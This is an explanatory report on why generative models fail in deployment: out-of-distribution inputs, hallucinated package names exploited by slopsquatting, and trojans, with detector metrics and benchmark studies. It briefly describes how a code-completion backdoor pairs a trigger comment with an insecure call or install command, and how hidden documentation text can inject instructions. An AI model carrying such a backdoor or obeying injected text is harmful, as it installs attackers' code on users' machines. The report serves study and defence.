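# Out-of-distribution failure, hallucination and trojans in deployed generative models

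## How generative models produce output, and three ways it goes wrong

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new text, computer code, images, audio or video resembling the examples its developers trained it on. The most widely used are large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots and coding assistants. Their output is sometimes wrong, for different reasons. The input may be unlike anything in the training data. The model may fabricate content that it has no basis for. Or someone may have planted hidden behaviour in the model, or may be steering it through text it is given. Any of these could lead a model to recommend a harmful software package, and the recommendation would look the same to the programmer who follows it. The causes all stem from how a model produces output, but which test would have caught the problem depends on the cause.

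### Tokens, training and generation

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The usual way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which finds the most common pair of neighbouring symbols, makes it a new symbol, and repeats. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, work through the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. The most common pair is then dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. On internet text, the procedure turns a hundred or so characters into a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Most common words are a single token, while a rare word or an odd package name becomes several.

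Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole text x, made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, is then a product (the bar means "given"):

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If a coding assistant gives the three tokens of a package name probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 in turn, the whole name has probability 0.18, the product of the three. This calculation does not include whether a package of that name exists.

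The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers start with random parameters and adjust them over a vast corpus; Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for its LLaMA-3 models. The quantity they push down is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the corpus:

loss(x) = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

A token that the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so training moves probability towards the tokens that came next in the corpus. Baptista and colleagues show that lowering this loss is the same as reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance, between the model's distribution of texts and the distribution behind the data. A flexible enough model with unlimited data would reproduce that distribution, including its mistakes.

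The result is a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into one. In supervised fine-tuning, developers apply the same loss to a much smaller set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model generates answers, a reward function that approximates human preferences scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise

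average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

where the reference model is the one from before this stage and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the new model close to it. From here on the probabilities reflect what earned reward as well as what was frequent in the corpus.

To generate output, the software around the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Russinovich, Salem and colleagues point out in *The Price of Intelligence* that applications usually sample from the probabilities, rather than always taking the most likely token, to get varied output. A model may therefore reproduce a fact correctly 99% of the time and get it wrong the other 1%. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) explains that during pretraining the model predicts each token from real text in the corpus. In use, however, it predicts from its own earlier output, so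 an early error affects later predictions. Russinovich and colleagues give the example of a model asked whether the sky is blue: if the first token happens to be "No", the model may go on to give an elaborate false explanation.

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it over many steps, working on the whole picture at once rather than from left to right. Baptista and colleagues describe text models that refine a whole block of tokens in a similar way. Training still aims to match the distribution of the examples.

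### The training distribution and deployment

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which a model's training examples came. For a language model, this is loosely all text, but developers change the distribution when they select a subset of the web, remove duplicates and harmful material, and adjust the mix of prose, code and mathematics. The distribution also covers more than the training examples themselves, so a Python function that nobody has written before can still be typical of it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the training distribution makes very unlikely or does not cover, though there is no sharp boundary. Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use.

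Deployment brings many such differences. Users write requests that no tester thought of. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe a working agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that builds prompts, calls tools and tracks the state of a task. The harness adds retrieved documents and tool results to the model's input, and the model's output may trigger further actions. The model receives all its input as one stream of tokens, with no strict boundary between instructions and data. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

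Time also matters, because training data stop at some date while software libraries keep changing and providers replace models with newer versions.

### The coding assistant and the bad package

Programmers rarely write all their code themselves. They install packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where anyone with an email address can upload one. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for help and runs a command from its answer that installs a malicious package. The package's code is now on the programmer's machine.

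One possible cause is that the codebase was out of distribution. The company's code might use an internal library that exists only on the company's servers. In public code, a library with that sort of name nearly always comes from PyPI, so the assistant gives PyPI as the source. If an outsider has registered the same name on PyPI, the programmer gets the outsider's code.

Models struggle with private libraries even when given the documentation. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) picked two libraries too recent for the tested models to have learned and put the full specification of every function a task needed into the prompt. On tasks from one library, the best of four models, Llama 3.1 70B, solved 36% at the first attempt without the specifications and 44% with them. In one failure, a smaller model called a function on a raw array although the specification in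 its prompt required a conversion first. These models date from 2024, but newer ones also do worse on altered code. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 63.3% to 36.8% after the researchers rewrote the codebases. Some of that drop may come from the rewritten code being harder rather than less familiar.

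The assistant may instead have made the name up. A hallucination is plausible content that is false or unsupported by the sources given, presented as fact. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the word confabulation. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) also applies the term to output that contradicts the prompt or the model's own earlier statements, and traces the problem to models approximating the statistics of their training data. A full explanation of why that leads to fabrication also involves rare facts and how tests reward guessing.

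An invented package name normally causes only an error message. But attackers can find out which names models tend to invent and register them, a practice known as slopsquatting. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five recent models and checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist when the models named them, and 104 of the invented names came from all five models. Registration seems to be rare so far, with outsiders taking about 1% of the invented names within six months. One of the registered packages carried malware, so by November, following a model's answer from April could install it.

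Someone may also have arranged the recommendation in advance. A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour deliberately planted in a model that stays hidden until a particular word, pattern or condition, called the trigger, activates it. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes trojan attacks on code-completion models. The attacker slips examples into the training data that pair a certain comment line with an insecure function call. The trained model completes ordinary files normally but produces the insecure call when the comment appears. The same method, with an install command in place of the function call, would make the model recommend the bad package.

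Prompt injection could also produce it, for example through a sentence hidden in a project's documentation. Here too an attacker is responsible, but the attacker manipulates the input, and the model itself may be unaltered.

| Failure | Cause | Adversary needed? | When it appears | Would ordinary testing show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution failure | Training did not cover inputs like this one | No | When use moves away from the training data | Often not, since tests tend to use familiar material |
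| Hallucination | The model fills a gap with plausible content | No, though attackers can exploit the result | At some rate on everyday requests | Usually, if someone checks the answers against a source |
| Trojan | Someone planted the behaviour | Yes | When the trigger is present | Hardly ever, unless a test happens to contain the trigger |

The entry on testing for out-of-distribution failure needs some qualification, because unfamiliar input does not always cause failure. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave simple problems in four deliberately obscure programming languages to six coding agents that had all scored between 73% and 80% on a mainstream benchmark. Their average scores on the new problems ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%, a large difference that the mainstream benchmark had concealed. The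 two strongest agents often wrote a Python program that generated the obscure code, in effect turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one.

The categories classify causes, and one wrong output can have several. An unfamiliar codebase may make the assistant more likely to invent a package name, and an attacker may already have registered that name. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) lists unfamiliar prompts and errors in the training data among the factors that can combine to produce a falsehood. Experts do not always settle on a single label either. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2026), eight experts judged 24 short scenarios of AI failure, and more than one kind of failure was plausible in four of the scenarios. The researchers also surveyed 960 US adults, who were widely aware of failures visible in the output,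 such as hallucination, but often unaware of those that began in how developers collected and used data. People will therefore probably call the bad package a hallucination, whatever caused it.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy of attacks, includes backdoors and prompt injection but excludes inaccuracy that no attacker caused. That scope makes sense for a security team, but an organisation that relied only on such a list would miss two of the three kinds of failure in the table.

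### Measuring a detector

Tests for these failures are often detectors, programs that give more suspect cases higher scores. Suppose a detector scores nine package recommendations. The four bad ones get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

Someone has to choose the score at which the detector raises an alarm. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four bad packages (a 75% detection rate) and one of the five harmless ones (a 20% false-positive rate). Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches every bad package but raises the false-positive rate to 40%. Raising it to 0.75 eliminates false alarms but misses half the bad packages.

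AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. Here the bad case scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the low false-positive rates that a busy team would tolerate.

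Calibration is a separate property that measures how well stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. The nine scores can be read as probabilities that a package is bad. The four scores above 0.5 average 0.75, and three of those four packages are bad. The five scores below 0.5 average 0.2, and one of those five packages is bad. At this coarse level, the detector is calibrated. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.85, because the cases would stay in the same order.

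Calibration also applies to the probabilities a language model gives its own answers. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

All these figures come from a sample in which nearly half the packages were bad, but the share is far lower in actual use. If 4% of 1,000 package mentions are invented, roughly the rate Churilov measured, and the detector keeps its 75% detection rate and 20% false-positive rate, it flags 30 of the 40 invented names and 192 of the 960 real ones. A package scoring above 0.5 then has about a 14% chance of being bad, compared with 75% among the nine in the sample.

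## Why unfamiliar inputs lead to errors

A model's error rate depends on the mix of inputs it receives. Developers train and test a model on inputs from one distribution, P, but users send it inputs from another, Q. A low error rate under P is evidence of a low error rate under Q only to the extent that the two distributions overlap.

### Why low training error is not enough

Let the loss ℓ(x) be 1 if the model answers input x incorrectly and 0 if it answers correctly. The error rate is the average of ℓ(x), weighted by how often each input occurs. An input that makes up a millionth of P adds at most a millionth to the error rate under P, so getting it right barely lowers the training loss. If the same input makes up a tenth of Q and the model gets it wrong, the error rate in use is at least 10%.

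Suppose 95% of the requests to a coding assistant involve familiar public libraries, with a 2% error rate, and 5% involve a company's internal code, with a 40% error rate. The true error rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 1.9% + 2.0% = 3.9%

A test made up only of familiar requests gives an error rate of 2%, about half the true rate. It also doesn't show that the internal code causes slightly more than half of all errors.

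If a test contains the right kinds of input in the wrong proportions, importance weighting can correct it. Write p(x) and q(x) for the probabilities of x under P and Q. Then

error under Q = average over P of [q(x) / p(x)] × ℓ(x)

This works because averaging over P multiplies each term by p(x), which cancels the p(x) in the denominator and leaves the average over Q. If 1% of the test requests involve internal code, the raw test error is 2.38%. Each of those requests gets a weight of 5% / 1% = 5, each familiar one gets 95% / 99% = 0.96, and the weighted error is 3.9%. The estimate is noisy because a test of 1,000 requests has only ten on internal code, so one more wrong answer among them raises the estimate by half a percentage point.

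The cancellation needs p(x) to be above zero wherever q(x) is. If the test has no internal code, the weight for internal code is 5% / 0, which is undefined, and reweighting the familiar requests cannot replace the missing data. The familiar requests contribute 1.9 percentage points to the true error, which could be anything from 1.9% to 6.9%, depending on how the model does on the other 5% of requests.

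Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, give a bound that does not require overlap. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error under Q ≤ measured error under P + 2B × TV(P, Q) + B × √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

B is the largest possible loss, and n is the number of examples. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. When the test contains no internal code, TV is 0.05 and B is 1, so the first two terms come to 12%, which is correct but loose. If P and Q have no inputs in common, TV is 1 and the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Zhao and colleagues state the bound for training error, but the last term suits a held-out test set better, because a model can memorise its training examples.

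### Changes in inputs, answers and length

The simplest kind of shift is a change in the inputs. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) gives the example of a vision system that has no training data from below-freezing weather and will be inaccurate in those conditions. The inputs can also change gradually, as when dirt builds up on a sensor, or because of a minor update to the sensor's software. For a coding assistant, the change might be a new framework or a customer with unusual code.

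The correct answer can also change while the question stays the same. A software package that was the standard choice in March may be abandoned by September. Importance weighting does not help here, because it changes how much each input counts but assumes that the loss on that input is the same as before. Giving the model the new information does not always help either. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested 14 models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,709 revised medical recommendations and supplied the full evidence. The study's main test model, the small Qwen3-4B, scored lower on fully incorporating a revision in its answer than on recognising it.

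Length is a third source of shift. Every step of a task may be familiar even when the whole task is much longer than any in post-training. After a coding assistant has worked in a codebase for several hours, most of its input is tool results and its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

Sometimes the model changes while the inputs stay the same. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026) reports a score of 90.0% for GPT-5.2 on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, in an attempt to reproduce a published score of 94.2%. The paper attributes the difference to a change in the model version over four months.

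### Shortcut learning

Several features of the training data often predict the same answer, and a low training loss does not show which one the model relies on. In public Python code, a package's import name is usually also its install name, as with "import requests" and "pip install requests". A model could do very well by copying the import name and memorising the well-known exceptions, such as PyYAML, which is imported as "yaml". The rule fails for a company's internal library, which has to be installed from a private server.

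In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that merely accompanied the right answer in training. Testing on more data from the training distribution will not expose the shortcut, because it works there too. To find it, a tester has to use inputs in which the feature and the right answer don't occur together. Attackers can also construct such inputs.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the passages from RACE, a reading-comprehension test with four options per question. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash still answered 67.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 96.3% with the passages and 25% expected from guessing. Much of its ordinary score therefore does not depend on reading the passage. The model may have used general knowledge, clues in the wording of the options, or memorized parts of the test.

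Another way is to change the answer options. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the results and confirmed 68 questions on which this was now the right choice. All six models did worse on the altered questions than on the same 68 in their original form:

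| Model | Original | Altered | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The other three models fell by 26 to 37 points. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned through the medicine would have kept its score, but this seems too strong. The altered questions require a model to be confident enough to reject all the other options instead of just finding the best one, which people may well find harder too. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points. Still, a loss of 38 points is hard to explain by difficulty alone, and the two models trained for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops.

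One possible shortcut is to favor well-known names, which are the right answer more often than obscure ones. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) first asked five small models questions without any options. When the researchers then added a list of options to the 1,529 questions the models had answered correctly, the models chose the correct option only 52% of the time. When "None of the Above" was correct, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, picked it 3.2% of the time and usually chose a popular name instead.

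Newer models do better on tests of this kind but still make the mistake. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option, told the models that there might be no valid one, and set a penalty for choosing anyway. Even on questions that they reliably solved in the original form, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 9.1% of the time and GPT-5-mini 12.8%. The much weaker GPT-4.1-nano did so 45.5% of the time. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* also removed right answers and tested eleven models. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate of false answers, but its rate still ranged from 17% on a test of reading long documents to 54% on a medical test with images.

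### What "out of distribution" means for a model trained on the web

It is harder to tell whether an input is new to a model trained on much of the web than to a vision system trained only on summer photographs, partly because developers rarely publish the web model's training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, add that such a model has several training distributions, one for each stage. They count an input as out of distribution if it is unlikely under the distribution of at least one stage that matters for the task. For example, a coding request in an odd format may resemble plenty of web text from pretraining but none of the post-training examples. The model may then fail to follow the instruction even though it has the knowledge it needs, so more pretraining data would be the wrong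 remedy.

The obvious way to define an "unlikely" input is by its rarity. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) made an early case for this definition, tracing the strengths and weaknesses of language models to the task of predicting the next word. Shift ciphers are a good test because they all replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, and the shifts differ only in how often they appear on the web. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well on the common shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and worse on the others.

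Reasoning models removed part of this weakness. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 decoded shifted text correctly. When encoding text, it wrote out correct intermediate steps but then gave a wrong final answer. QwQ-32B kept rechecking its decoded text because the words were nonsense, and ran out of tokens before answering. Both models are now old, and an agent that can run code can handle any shift with a few lines of Python.

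The rarity of a text is hard to measure. A text's probability shrinks with its length, so even an ordinary text can have a tiny probability. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.5, the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. A useful measure has to compare a text with others of the same kind, and the result depends on how the tester defines that kind.

A second definition counts an input as out of distribution when all its parts are familiar but their combination is new. This fits programming well, since most new programs combine known functions. But it makes almost every input out of distribution unless the tester decides which combinations are different enough to matter.

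The third definition, material dated after the training cutoff, is the easiest to apply. The model did not train on that exact text, but a program written yesterday in ordinary Python may be entirely typical of its training data, while an obscure library from 2015 can be unfamiliar. The cutoff helps predict which facts a coding assistant knows, such as which packages exist, but it is a poor guide to whether the assistant can write the code.

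### Experiments with known training data

Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of definition by training small models on data they created. The texts were short strings of letters, and each task applied two operations in a row. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models wrote out the intermediate steps before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning.

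On combinations from training, the models got the whole output right 100% of the time. When the researchers trained models on three of the four possible ordered pairs of operations and tested them on the fourth, accuracy was 0.01%. It was 0% when the test used an operation that had never appeared in training. The models tended to apply the nearest pattern they had learned. In one variation, models learned the two different operations in one order and were tested on them in the other. All the final answers were right, because the order does not affect the result, but none of the written reasoning was. A tester who checked only the answers would have concluded that these models had generalised.

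Changes in length caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and often added or dropped letters to get back to four. However, the models quickly learned the new task when fine-tuned on a set in which it made up about 0.015% of the data.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They found the same result in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B after fine-tuning on their data. The experiment is convincing evidence that correct-looking steps can come from copying patterns, but it is a poor guide to how often larger models fail. A model trained on only two operations has little basis for learning that operations combine freely, whereas a web corpus contains many examples of this.

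*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that is not caused by a lack of ability. The researchers put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of easy multiple-choice questions and wrote two sets of answers. In the first set, signed "Alice", questions with label A got the right answer and questions with label B got a refusal. In the second, signed "Bob", this was reversed. After fine-tuning on 1,500 of these transcripts, half from each set, Google's small Gemma 3 1B model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

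The next stage was reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all with label A, with a reward for each correct answer. Accuracy on label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. Accuracy on label B fell from 0.40 to zero, even though the questions were the same.

A simplified model explains why. Treat the system as a mixture that uses policy i (Alice or Bob) with weight wᵢ, where the weights come from adjustable scores in the same way that token probabilities do. Reinforcement learning changes the score of policy i at the rate

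wᵢ × (average reward of policy i − average reward of the whole mixture)

Suppose Alice and Bob have equal weights, and Alice earns 0.6 on label A while Bob earns 0. The mixture earns 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. The scores keep moving this way until the model nearly always answers as Alice. The calculation doesn't involve label B, but the model still acquires Alice's refusals on label B along with the rest of her behaviour.

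In another version, the labels were years, and each policy answered questions up to its own cutoff year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions improved accuracy for 2025, and further training on 2026 questions did the same for 2026. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, which was inevitable because none of the policies the researchers built in answered them. But the experiment illustrates how a developer could keep updating a model on recent tasks, see an improvement each time, and still have a model that fails on next year's tasks.

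Barzdukas and colleagues present this as an existence proof and do not claim that ordinary training produces such neat policies. The main result also held in other models, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The result is a reason to doubt that good results on post-training tasks must carry over to other tasks of equal difficulty.

### GSM-Symbolic and newer models

GSM-Symbolic (2024) was an influential attempt to show the same brittleness in ordinary language models. It took 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems, and made 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. It reported that accuracy dropped consistently across 25 models and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In a harder version, adding a single clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

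Later work has weakened the main result. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models, accounting for the dependence between versions of the same problem. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for about half of the eight. Some models were evidently bad at arithmetic with large numbers, which is a different fault from depending on familiar wording.

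More recent models' scores drop only slightly on the same test. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran 14 model configurations, the newest being GPT-5.1, and found an average drop of 2.4 percentage points. They then rewrote the scenarios as well, for example turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour, while keeping the calculation the same. The average drop grew to 8.3 points, and reasoning models did hardly any better than the rest.

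The larger figure is somewhat overstated. Singh and colleagues used the results of three older models to filter out many of the versions that looked easy, so the remaining ones were harder by design. Some rewrites also added a calculation, such as changing the $11 a shopper has left to 1% of $1,100. The researchers' method lowered accuracy by 5% on a benchmark from 2022 but did not lower it on one from November 2025. This fits the idea that models have partly memorised the older tests, which would mean the original scores were too high.

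*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems. The stronger models mostly handled rewording and format changes, and only GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed when the researchers added distracting material. The problem has shrunk a great deal since 2024, at least for grade-school maths.

### Do scale, reasoning and tools solve the problem?

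Optimists can point to this trend and to the performance of the best coding agents in Sharma and colleagues' test of obscure programming languages. Broader training data leaves fewer inputs unfamiliar, and a model that can reason or write programs can work around many of the remaining gaps.

Wang and colleagues accept that scaling helps but argue that it has a limit, which they call the parameter coverage ceiling. An input lies beyond the ceiling if no feasible change to the model's parameters would bring the expected loss on it below a chosen tolerance. They say this is true of inputs that need information absent from both the training data and the prompt, such as yesterday's news or a private document, and of inputs that need exact computation, such as multiplying twenty-digit numbers.

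The case for the first kind is nearly conclusive, since no amount of training on public code can teach a model what is on a company's private server. The case for the second is less certain, because Wang and colleagues rely mainly on a 2023 study of models failing at exact arithmetic and acknowledge that they have not given a rigorous proof.

Wang and colleagues propose solving this with an agent, which they define narrowly as a system that diagnoses how an input is unfamiliar, chooses among several responses, can use something outside the model (such as a search engine, a calculator or a human), and checks the result, trying again if the check fails. Such a system can handle every input the model can, plus any that the outside resources add. They admit that this is true by definition. How reliably an agent carries out the four steps is still an open question.

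The first step, detecting a gap in the model's knowledge, may be the hardest. The National Academies wrote in 2023 that AI models "do not know what they do not know", and a model that does not detect a gap will not look anything up. Always looking things up is wasteful if added knowledge helps only with facts that training did not cover, which is the claim in the title of the clinical study with GPT-5.2.

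Wang and colleagues concede that agents also bring new ways to fail. A search can return the wrong document, and small errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes 20 steps without a mistake only 82% of the time. They argue that these failures are at least visible, because someone can inspect a retrieved document or a tool's output. This is an advantage over a model that produces only a wrong answer, but it depends on someone checking, which is less likely when agents work for hours without supervision.

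So tools reduce the problem, but some of the remaining errors come from the model's choice of sources rather than gaps in its knowledge. If the coding assistant searches PyPI before it recommends a package, it will no longer recommend an invented name that nobody has registered. But if an outsider has registered the name of an internal library, the search will find that package, and the assistant will recommend it with more apparent support than before. Checking the company's own package index first would prevent this, provided that someone has connected the index to the assistant.

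## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and measuring the damage

Developers can deal with unfamiliar inputs at two stages. While a model is in use, a detector can flag these inputs as they arrive, so that the system can look something up, ask a person or decline. Before release, a tester can estimate how much performance will drop on the inputs users will send. Success at one does not imply success at the other. For example, a detector might flag every request in Swahili even though the model answers Swahili well.

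### Four scores for a single input

The oldest scores come from classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed classes. A classifier computes a raw score fₖ(x), called a logit, for each class k and rescales the logits into probabilities. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these:

MSP(x) = max over k of p(k | x), where p(k | x) = exp fₖ(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x)

Low confidence is treated as a sign of an unfamiliar input, on the assumption that a model is unsure about things it has not seen. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can flag familiar inputs and miss unfamiliar ones. A classifier can have low confidence on a familiar kind of photograph because the photograph contains two objects and both labels are right. A classifier of cats and dogs can have high confidence on an airplane if the airplane happens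 to have features that separate cats from dogs. Language models constantly have the first problem, because ordinary text often allows many reasonable next words.

The energy score uses the logits before rescaling:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp fₖ(x)

Logits of 10 and 8 give the same maximum probability as logits of 2 and 0, 0.88, but the energies are −10.1 and −2.1. The energy score relies on familiar inputs producing larger logits overall, and so lower energy. Training does not guarantee this, because the cross-entropy loss depends only on the differences between logits. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images through. On average, scores based on logits, including maximum probability and energy, also let through more than 60% of the unfamiliar images. A text classifier trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another let through at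 least 92% of the examples from two other datasets. One of those datasets has the same task, so failing to flag its examples may do little harm.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the model's internal representation of the input, a list of numbers z that one of its layers computes:

d(x)² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the representations of familiar inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix. A departure from μ counts for more in directions where familiar inputs vary little. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, moving 3 units from μ along the first gives a distance of 3, while moving 10 units along the second gives a distance of 1. The assumption is that familiar inputs form a roughly bell-shaped cloud and unfamiliar ones fall outside it.

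Unfamiliar inputs may not stand out from the training data if the model never learned the features that distinguish them. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The AUROC for detecting the dogs as unfamiliar was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had never required the model to tell dogs from cats. In larger classifiers, keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the researchers needed examples of the unfamiliar data to find those directions, and the best ones for one dataset worked poorly on others.

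The distance can rank inputs backwards. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) used ordinary tweets as the reference and hate speech as the class to detect. The hateful tweets had a more distant centre but clustered more tightly around it, so many of them were closer to the reference than ordinary tweets were. The AUROC was 0.444, although a classifier trained with labels on the same nine features reached 0.644. Another score, used to detect spam, had mostly been measuring message length, and its AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530 after Saghir matched the two groups for length.

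The fourth score, perplexity, comes directly from a language model's token probabilities:

perplexity(x) = exp(−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] / n)

Dividing by n removes the effect of length. For example, if every token has probability 0.5, the perplexity is 2 however long the text is. Perplexity can detect unfamiliar text only if such text is harder to predict. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested this on OLMo, a model with a public training corpus, and found that perplexity correlated closely with how often a statement's word sequences appeared in the corpus.

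Because perplexity averages over tokens, a few odd ones may barely change it. Suppose 495 tokens of a 500-token answer have probability 0.5 and the five tokens of a strange package name have probability 0.001. The perplexity is 2.13, compared with 2 if every token had probability 0.5. Averaging representations over a text has the same drawback. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) studied a summarisation model trained on BBC articles. With a threshold that passed 95% of familiar articles, the Mahalanobis distance missed 92% of articles from CNN. Replacing the plain average with learned weights on individual tokens reduced this to 13%. The gain was much smaller on translation, where the new method still missed about 70% of unfamiliar inputs.

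### Why likelihood alone misleads

A generative model learns to give its training data a high likelihood, so a low likelihood ought to reveal an unfamiliar input. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image models. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned a higher likelihood to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, than to new CIFAR-10 images. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the new CIFAR-10 images 3.464, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

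Three kinds of generative model showed the effect, and averaging five separately trained models did not remove it. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. Images of a single flat colour scored best, at 0.589.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to pixel statistics. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's vary less, so SVHN "sits inside" CIFAR-10, near the middle of the distribution, where the density is high. When they made images greyer, which reduces the variation, the likelihood rose as predicted.

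*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) makes a related argument, that likelihood favours simple images, and proposes a correction:

score(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

L(x) is the size of the image in bits after ordinary file compression. An image of a house number needs few bits under the model but also compresses well, so it loses its advantage.

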